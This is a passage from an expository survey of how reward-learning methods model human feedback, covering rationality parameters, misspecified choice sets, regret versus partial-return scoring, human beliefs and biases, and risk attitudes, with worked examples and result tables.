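A wrong β does not harm the ranking of policies when data are unlimited, but it can harm it greatly when the robot has only a few answers. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β was much more harmful than underestimating it.

The coffee-cup example shows the same asymmetry. Suppose the robot gives equal prior probabilities to the careful weights (−1, −2), which are correct, and the hurried weights (−1, −0.5). The person has β = 1 and compares A with B five times. Averaging over all the answers they might give produces the following results.

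| β the robot assumes | Average log loss after five answers |
|---|---|
| No learning | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 0.49 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.08 |

Underestimating β by a factor of three does little harm, but overestimating it by the same factor makes the robot do worse on average than if it had ignored the answers. This is because about one time in eight the human makes three or more mistakes, and the robot that assumes β = 3 then becomes almost certain of the wrong weights. More answers would eventually correct it.

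Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound. If the person chooses an option that is worse than the best by g, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βg), so it falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains one of the best-fitting rewards at any β, and a low β only makes the robot less confident.

They recommend estimating β separately for each type of feedback, because steering a robot arm may be much harder than comparing two videos of it. People first give feedback for a few rewards assigned by the researchers. Since these rewards are known, the program can find the β that best explains the answers. In simulated gridworlds with linear rewards, estimating β from five answers for each of four known rewards worked almost as well as using the true β. When feedback was very noisy, estimating β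 worked far better than assuming β = 1.

Fitting β also improved learning from some simulated people whose biases don't follow the Boltzmann formula, such as short-sighted people and those who attend to the most intense moment, although a robot with the correct model often did much better still. It didn't help with optimists, because their best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so a value from the calibration tasks was a poor guide to a new reward. With very strong optimism, no reward made the Boltzmann formula fit the behaviour well. With extreme short-sightedness, many rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well, so no choice of β was enough to identify the right one.

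β also affects which questions a robot should ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback at high β, but comparisons were more informative at low β, even when β was the same for both. A person who demonstrates almost at random has a huge number of paths to choose from, most of which reveal little about the reward, while a robot can pick two paths whose comparison is informative. So although demonstrations should come first when a robot collects both, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues proved, a robot with an unreliable demonstrator may do better to skip them.

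In a study with seven people, each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers made the controls slip so that demonstrations were difficult. They fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose which type of feedback to request. The sample is small, and the method depends on people being able to pursue a reward that isn't their own.

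### Options the person never considered

As Jeon and colleagues warned, a robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from, and this can do more harm than a wrong β. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

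Freedman and colleagues tested different versions of this error in four gridworlds with lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best path from their real set of options, while the robot assumed a different set. The table gives the average regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the real options. Each average comes from 24 pairs of randomly generated option sets.

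| Robot's assumed set | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. When the person had the best option, the errors also cancelled out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be mistaken for the other, because every harmful error is then matched by one that helps by the same amount. Real errors are unlikely to be so balanced, because a designer is probably more likely to include options the person never noticed than to forget ones they did notice.

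The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes. Suppose obstacles leave only terrible paths for the coffee cup, and the person demonstrates the best one, which has length 6 and crosses the laptop. The robot doesn't know about the obstacles and assumes the alternatives were A and B. At β = 1, the person's true weights of (−1, −2) give this demonstration a probability of 0.5%, while the opposite weights, (1, 2), give it 98%. The robot concludes that the person likes long paths and wants the cup to pass over the laptop.

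Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large set of options, since this makes it less likely that the person's choice will be the worst in it. But their most realistic example shows that a large set can also mislead the robot. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the square labelled "goal", and the best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It took the demonstration as evidence that the person had rejected that path, and had a regret of 0.67. Making the set larger wouldn't have helped, because the robot needed to know which paths the person had thought of. Freedman and colleagues propose that when a choice looks implausible, robots could ask the person which options they considered.

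## What people judge when they compare two behaviours

A robot with the correct β and the set of options a person considered can still misinterpret their comparisons if it is wrong about what they are scoring. The logistic rule turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability, but it doesn't specify what the scores measure. When people compare whole trajectories, total reward is a natural choice. But researchers often show people short segments that end before the task is finished, so people may also judge what is likely to happen next.

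### Partial return and regret

The usual score for a segment is its partial return, the sum of the rewards earned within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores where the segment starts and ends. In their example, a robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. In one segment the robot moves two steps towards the goal, and in another it moves two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each half the time, although most people would presumably prefer the first.

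They propose scoring segments by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If V*(s) is the highest total reward available from state s, and every action has a certain outcome, then

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

Suppose the robot starts six steps from the goal, so V*(start) is −6. After two steps towards the goal, V*(end) is −4 and the regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. After two steps away, V*(end) is −8 and the regret is 4. The choice rule is still logistic, so at β = 1 a person who judges by regret picks the segment that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

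If actions have uncertain outcomes, the regret of each step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. This formula measures the quality of the decision, regardless of luck. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it still has positive regret if the ticket cost more than its expected winnings.

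### How people judged a delivery van

To find out which score people use, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

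A model that assigned every answer a probability of 50% would have an average log loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, equivalent to giving each observed answer a probability of about 54% and 57%. Regret therefore fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because participants could say they had no preference, and no logistic model can have a loss below 0.69 on such an answer.

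People's choices give more direct evidence that they look beyond the segment. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, they tended to favour the segment that put the van in a better position (rank correlations of at least 0.3).

The researchers then used the preferences to learn rewards, and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced policies that scored above 0.9. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. The comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the data solely to improve its results. Without those data, partial return did worse than random behaviour.

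Regret takes more computation because V* changes whenever the program updates its reward estimate. Knox and colleagues used a linear reward, which let them avoid planning again after each update. They computed the feature expectations of a fixed set of policies in advance, then estimated V* as roughly the highest value among those policies under the current weights.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

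Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons determine the optimal policies if people judge by regret. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so people's favourite segments are exactly those made up of optimal actions. Any reward that predicts the same preferences must make the same segments optimal, and therefore has the same optimal policies. The proof holds whether or not people make random mistakes, but it assumes that they can recognise optimal behaviour.

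Partial return offers no such guarantee. Suppose a program adds 2 to the reward for every step in the goal example, so each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change, but the robot now earns more by never reaching the goal.

Learning from partial-return preferences can also fail when people make no mistakes. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning w or losing 10, and the safe alternative pays nothing. A person who judges by partial return prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether w is 9 or 11. These preferences therefore don't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is only if w is above 10. If the person sometimes made mistakes, the frequency of those mistakes would reveal how large w is.

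### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the program assumes partial return, the program will still look for a number for each step whose sum predicts their answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that this number is not the reward but the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

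The advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any worse action. In the goal example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, although both have a reward of −1.

Using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm in the original task. The robot can earn at most 0 from any state, and only by always taking one of the best actions. Learning is also easier, because the robot no longer needs to look ahead. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why partial return has worked well in practice despite describing people poorly.

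However, estimation errors can cause trouble, because we can't tell from comparisons between segments of equal length whether every estimate is too high by the same amount. If each is too high by 1.1, a step towards the goal earns 1.1 and a step away loses 0.9. The robot then gains 0.2 every time it steps back and forth, so it never finishes. If every loop loses reward instead, the robot will end the task even when it should continue indefinitely, as on a patrol.

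Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. They compared robots that used the estimated advantage as a reward with robots that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the most rewarding loop's total reward predicted which robot would do better. Adding steps after the end of the task, with their reward fixed at zero, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since adding a constant doesn't change which action has the highest advantage.

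An advantage also depends on the environment in which people gave their answers. If someone moves the goal, a robot rewarded for steps towards the old location will go to the wrong place, while the original reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal would still work.

The same distinction changes how one interprets RLHF for chatbots, but not the computation. Developers usually train the model to maximise the reward of each response separately, even within a conversation. If raters judge by partial return, this training ignores a response's effect on later turns. If they judge by regret, the learned score already includes that effect, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. Knox and colleagues prefer the regret interpretation because it is more consistent, but it requires raters to anticipate how a conversation will continue.

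### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers to fit the model. They used a similar delivery game and again taught participants the reward. Some participants saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these scores themselves. A third group were asked either which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or which reflected "better decision-making" (for regret), instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?"

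| Method | Target score | People (method / control) | Did answers fit the target better? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Show the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
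| Train people, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |

Showing the score is only a proof of concept, since a designer who could calculate it would already know the reward. Training had clear effects within one game, while the effects of rewording were small. The evidence is weaker than the p-values alone would indicate, because the tests compared individual answers, and answers from the same person aren't independent. The researchers also judged the learned rewards by looking at performance curves, without a significance test.

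Training people to use partial return made their answers fit that model better but made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. Regret training may have failed to carry over to a new game because calculating regret is tiring, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because people's answers fitted regret better without training than they fitted partial return with training.

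In another version of the game, tunnels moved the van to random places, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping people would take luck into account. The answers instead moved significantly towards regret, which doesn't account for luck. A designer therefore can't assume a new question will have the intended effect.

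Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that it is legitimate to change how people answer, because doing so leaves their rewards alone and changes only how they express them. They add that every model will leave some gap between predicted and actual answers, and that developers may prefer a model that is easier to learn from. No question is completely neutral, so a designer who doesn't choose the wording carefully still influences the answers.

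"Which path do you prefer?" can refer to the outcome or to the decision, and people may interpret it differently, so there is good reason to specify which is meant. Asking about each separately could also provide more information. If someone bought a lottery ticket and won, for example, the answer about the outcome would show that winning is better than losing, and the answer about the decision would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

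Teaching people a formula is riskier outside an experiment. Participants in these studies had been told what to value, so the studies can't show whether training leaves people's own values intact. The person with the coffee cup, for example, may care about tilt, which the robot has no feature for. If a designer trains them to add up path length and laptop crossings, their answers will fit the model almost perfectly but won't reflect their concern about tilt. The training would also remove the unexplained answers that could have alerted the robot to a missing feature.

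### Beliefs that look like preferences

The regret model assumes that people know the best outcome that could follow each segment. But people can only judge by what they expect to follow, and their expectations may be wrong.

Suppose the person with the coffee cup cares only about path length, at −1 per unit, and about spilling coffee on the laptop, at −20 per spill. They think the cup has a 10% chance of spilling each time it crosses the laptop. Each crossing therefore lowers the reward they expect by 2, and they choose exactly like someone with weights (−1, −2) on path length and crossings. But the cup is sealed and can't spill. A robot that assumes the person knows this will conclude that they dislike crossings in themselves. It will keep taking detours that the person wouldn't want if they knew about the seal.

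Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs affect feedback in this way. They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help plan routes for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The goal was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges. Participants never saw the elf walk the route, so they couldn't find out whether it would slip.

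Participants first rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside an edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that stopped the elf and made it replan. The researchers scored each person's feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best ones for slippery ground and for stable ground.

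The table gives, in standard deviations, the effects of telling people that the ground was stable. Negative numbers mean that people expected less slipping or favoured routes closer to the edges. The researchers analysed people who saw pictures of grass separately from those who saw pictures of ice.

| Effect | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| On the expected chance of slipping | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| On feedback, through the change in this expectation | −0.59 (95% interval −0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
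| On feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The instructions therefore shifted feedback by about one standard deviation in total, even though the goal stayed the same. The measured belief accounted for just over half of this shift with grass and a third of it with ice. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't solve the problem.

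It is less certain how much of the effect came from beliefs. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so something else could have influenced both a person's rating and their feedback. Some people may also have taken "be careful" as a hint about which paths to choose. On the other hand, a single rating is a crude measure of belief, so some of the effect attributed to "other routes" may have come from beliefs that the rating missed. The study also used an extreme contrast between safe and dangerous ground, and it didn't train a reward on the feedback.

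### Estimating what people believe

A robot could avoid this error by estimating people's beliefs first. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act almost optimally in the world as they imagine it. They apply the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to each action's long-run value,

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], and V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

The expectation is over the next states s′ that the person believes the action could lead to. The program uses the person's actions in tasks with known rewards R to find the beliefs that make those actions most probable. It can then keep these beliefs fixed and infer the reward in a new task.

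One known task isn't enough to infer a person's beliefs, because any behaviour would fit someone who believed that every action led straight to the goal. The program therefore needs several tasks with different goals, or an assumption that the person's beliefs are close to the truth. In a simulated grid, the method of Reddy and colleagues recovered the reward of a person with false beliefs, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning couldn't do. Estimating the beliefs and the reward at the same time worked much less well.

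The researchers also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander. The beliefs that best explained the players' actions matched a slower version of the game, which fits their tendency to crash as if they had underestimated gravity. The program then used these beliefs to infer where each player was trying to go, and chose the action that would take the lander there in the actual game. With this help, players landed safely significantly more often, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results support the estimated beliefs, but the researchers tested whether such beliefs improve reward learning only in the simulation. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, and in continuous tasks the researchers described them with at most seven numbers.

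### Separating goals from expectations

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, avoid the need for known tasks by learning people's expectations together with their reward. They score a segment by its bootstrapped return,

Σ r(s, a) + V(end),

where V(end) is the reward that the person expects after the segment, whether or not they are right.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with treasure to the right, and a person wrongly believes that leaving by the left side brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. They therefore prefer the robot to move left. A program that assumes the person judges by regret and has accurate beliefs will infer that something on the left is rewarding. If the program assumes bootstrapped return instead, it can give the left end a high value V without giving it any reward r. It can separate V from r because V counts only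 where a segment ends, while r counts at every step. If two segments end in the same place, V cancels and the comparison depends only on the reward.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if people compare segments by imagining how each would continue and if a reward can express their preferences over endless futures. The continuation they imagine can be wrong, but it must follow consistent rules, and its starting point can't matter in the long run.

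Their table below shows whether unlimited comparisons lead to a reward that matches the person's goals. The rows give the score the person uses, and the columns give the score the program assumes.

| Person uses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct |
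| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The top row shows that assuming people judge by regret can also be a mistake. Suppose that in a good state, staying gives slightly less reward than leaving, but leaving leads to a bad state where every action gives a large negative reward. A person who judges single steps by partial return prefers leaving. If the program treats this preference as evidence that leaving has the higher advantage, the robot will leave the good state whenever it can.

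Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table, but it needs a lot of data. In a simulated 5 × 5 grid, the program recovered the same reward from two people with the same goal but different beliefs. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step segments to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, over eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from 50 people. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state.

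### Beliefs about what the robot can do

People may also misjudge how well the robot will behave after training. For example, a car might have a choice between a short road beside a cliff and a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a person who prefers it could lead a less capable car to drive off the cliff.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) ask what it would mean for a preference to be rational. Their model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the person expects the robot to follow. They define the ideal beliefs as those whose resulting preferences would produce the best policy that training can achieve, and these beliefs need not assume that the robot is perfect.

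Under simplifying assumptions, they bound the loss from other beliefs by δ / (1 − γ), where δ is the largest difference between the person's estimate of an action's value and the ideal estimate. If γ is 0.99, an error of 1 in the estimate could cause a loss of up to 100. The proof also assumes that the ideal estimates are the trained policy's true values, which the definition of ideal beliefs doesn't guarantee.

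An experiment tested the idea on a grid with cliffs, where the robot sometimes acted at random. The simulated person assumed either the right or the wrong amount of randomness. The table gives the average return after training.

| Randomness the person assumes | Robot: 0% | Robot: 10% | Robot: 30% | Robot: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
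| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, with 10% randomness, the robot did better when the person wrongly assumed it was perfect. Underestimating a perfect robot made the result at least 4.4 points worse, while believing that a very clumsy robot was perfect made it only 1.1 points worse. Assuming a perfect robot, as the regret model does, was therefore a fairly good approximation in this grid.

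Dandekar and colleagues asked three groups of people to compare faster and more cautious driving by a self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched videos of the car driving well, another watched it crash and a third saw no video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen crashes favoured cautious driving significantly more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Across random pairs from these two groups, the person who had seen crashes would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The crashes may have made people think about danger in general without changing what they expected from this particular car.

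Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about the robot's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. A robot could also teach people through its own actions. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), simulated users corrected their beliefs about how a robot moved significantly faster when it chose its actions to teach them than when it left them to learn passively. Correcting a false belief is easier to justify than training people to follow a formula, because it still lets them judge the behaviour by whatever matters to them. Correcting real people's beliefs may be difficult, though. Shaheen and colleagues point out that beliefs about risk often survive contrary evidence, and that someone who never lets a robot near an edge will never see that it doesn't slip.

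## Human models with bias, limited attention and risk attitudes

Chan and colleagues' simulated robots learned well from biased people because they were given the bias, and Reddy and colleagues could estimate people's beliefs because they knew the reward in some tasks. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that a designer who knows neither the bias nor the reward can't infer them from any amount of behaviour, even with a program that favours simple explanations.

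### Why behaviour cannot separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward r and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward and planner can produce it. For example, someone with reward r who always maximises it behaves exactly like someone with reward −r who always minimises it.

The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because exp(βr) = exp((−β)(−r)). A person with weights (−1, −2) and β = 1 picks path B over path A 73% of the time. So does a person with weights (1, 2) and β = −1, who likes long paths and laptop crossings but usually picks the option they like less. A person with no preferences could also pick B 73% of the time out of habit. A robot that accepted the second explanation would choose the longest path it could find over the laptop.

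Researchers normally exclude this explanation by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. No record of choices could confirm this assumption, however many situations it covers, because all three explanations can predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the perverse explanations are at most slightly more complex than the true one. Changing "maximise r" to "minimise −r" takes two changes of sign, which hardly lengthen the program. The habit explanation needs only a program for the behaviour and a reward of zero. The true explanation can't be much shorter than that, because running the true planner on the true reward also generates the behaviour.

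The true explanation could still be shorter by some fixed amount that depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it is, because a full account of someone's values and biases contains more information than their behaviour does. They conclude that a program needs normative assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone.

### Learning the bias from many tasks

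Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn people's biases while making only a few assumptions about them. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A program that assumed a different bias, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

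They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't exclude someone who minimises −r in every task, so they also assume either that the program knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The program represents the planner by a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward and outputs action probabilities. Because the network is differentiable, the program can adjust either the network or the reward until the output matches the person's behaviour. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the program first trains the network on those tasks, then keeps it fixed while searching for the rewards in the other tasks. If no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the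 rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 12 simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids. One person planned optimally. Five had a bias: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, and overconfidence or underconfidence about where a move would lead. The other six were copies of these people with Boltzmann noise added. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over all 12 people.

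| Human model | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Without the assumption that people are close to optimal, the program predicted behaviour better but learned almost nothing useful about the reward. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of actions on new maps, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A designer who chose between the two programs by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that learned less about the reward.

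The learned models beat the assumed ones, outperforming Boltzmann rationality by 7 to 10 percentage points, but all of these programs used the network, which plans only approximately. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. It beat both learned models on all six people without added noise, five of whom were biased. It did much worse on people with added noise, falling to 9% for two of them, probably because it treated their random moves as evidence about the reward.

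These grids also made the task easier, since a robot could do well just by finding the best square, where even a biased person often ended up. The programs were given the simulated people's behaviour on 8,000 grids, far more than a real person could provide. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, programs will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

### Mistakes that persist

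Boltzmann rationality treats every mistake as an independent accident. But people have habits, and someone who took a poor route yesterday will probably take it again today. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model this by applying the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single trajectories:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The person draws one policy and keeps it, so each action reveals something about the next.

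The model also needs a starting distribution over policies, before it takes reward into account. Laidlaw and Dragan use one with a parameter α, where a small α favours policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the person with the coffee cup has only paths A and B, and B's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1 and the paper's α of 0.2, the two models predict the next path as follows.

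| Times the person has taken A | Chance of A next, Boltzmann rationality | Chance of A next, policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 33% |
| 1 | 27% | 79% |
| 4 | 27% | 95% |

On real tasks the set of policies is too large for exact calculation. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a random vector as an extra input, so each vector gives a different policy. Training favours policies that earn a high return and penalises the network if its policies are too alike. They then generate thousands of trajectories from these policies and train a second network to predict each next action from the earlier ones.

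In recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance in all three kitchens tested. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, although its only human data came from what it had seen of the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

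Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners using each model. Those trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, but they were tested with a program imitating human play. Robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from adapting to the partner during the game.

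The model assumes that the reward is known, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work. The cup example suggests how that inference would change. Suppose the robot is deciding between the careful weights (−1, −2) and the hurried weights (−1, −0.5), and the person takes path A four times. This multiplies the odds of the hurried weights by 29 under Boltzmann rationality, but by only 2.1 under the policy distribution. The first trip accounts for a factor of 1.8, and the other three add little because they are what one would expect from a habit. This protects the robot from counting one mistake four times. However, it also slows learning from a person who keeps taking A because they prefer it, so the robot would need to watch them in other situations.

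### Overweighting rare accidents

Some errors consistently go in one direction, which psychologists have measured. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. In its later version, cumulative prospect theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give rare extreme outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify.

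Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, combine this theory with the Bradley–Terry model. The choice rule is still logistic, but the value of an action is

V = Σ πᵢ v(w · φ(oᵢ) − r₀),

where oᵢ is a possible outcome, r₀ is the reference point and πᵢ is the weight the person gives the outcome. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, v(x) is x^0.88 for a gain and −2.25(−x)^0.88 for a loss.

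To see how the weights can distort a learned reward, suppose that spilling coffee on the laptop is as bad as 20 extra units of path length. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed the weighting curve

W(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

with δ = 0.69 for losses. The table shows what a program would infer from choices at different levels of risk if it assumed that people maximise expected reward. To isolate the effect of the weights, it leaves out random mistakes and the curve v.

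| Chance of a spill | Weight the person gives it | Inferred cost of a spill (true cost 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 79 |
| 10% | 17% | 34 |
| 50% | 45% | 18 |

A program trained only on 1% risks overstates the cost of a spill about fourfold. If the robot later faces a 50% risk, it will accept a detour of 40 units to avoid it, but the person would accept only 9. Varying the risk exposes the error, because no single cost fits all three rows. Tung and colleagues use a different curve, exp(−(−ln p)^γ), which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed. With an exponent of 0.69, it gives a 1% risk a weight of 5.7%, so the overstatement would be nearly sixfold.

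In one simulation, a robot moved among pedestrians, and five features, including the robot's progress and the number of collisions, described the result. Simulated people compared actions using either expected reward or cumulative prospect theory. When they used prospect theory, a program that estimated the theory's parameters along with the reward weights chose better actions than one that assumed expected reward. When they used expected reward, the simpler program did better.

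These results are preliminary, and Tung and colleagues have yet to test the method with people. They scored each program by the actions it chose, which doesn't directly show how accurate the inferred weights were. They also estimated the risks of each action from 50 simulated runs, so the smallest nonzero risk they could estimate was 2%.

Even with an accurate model of how a person weights probabilities, the designer must decide whether overweighting rare accidents is a mistake, because the person's choices fit either description. If it is a mistake, the robot should combine the true cost of 20 with the true probabilities. If the person would defend their extra caution on reflection, the robot should be cautious too.

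### Differences that people don't notice

When people choose two responses about equally often, the Bradley–Terry model infers that the responses are about equally good. But one of them might contain a serious error that few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases with the formula

log-odds = η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought. Both β and η can vary from one comparison to the next. Here β measures how much attention the person gives to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the first response or a familiar format. With η = 0, a difference of 0.1 with β = 1 and a difference of 2 with β = 0.05 both lead people to pick the better response 52.5% of the time.

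Xing presents the formula as a simplification motivated by the economic theory of rational inattention, not as a strict consequence of it. In this theory, people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. If each unit of information takes effort κ, the log-odds of the choice given the evidence depend on the difference in reward divided by κ, so β = 1/κ.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if most people are right about every pair. In Xing's example, three responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of people pick A over B and 60% pick A over C, but 88% pick B over C because B and C have a similar layout and are easy to compare. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward of 1.11 relative to C, and A only 0.98. This order follows from the Borda count, since B beats the other responses 64% of the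 time on average and A beats them 60% of the time.

A more flexible reward model can't fix this, because labels alone don't determine Δ, β and η separately. Any proposed reward can fit the data perfectly with some choice of defaults η. This is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, except that inattention and default tendencies replace the unknown planner.

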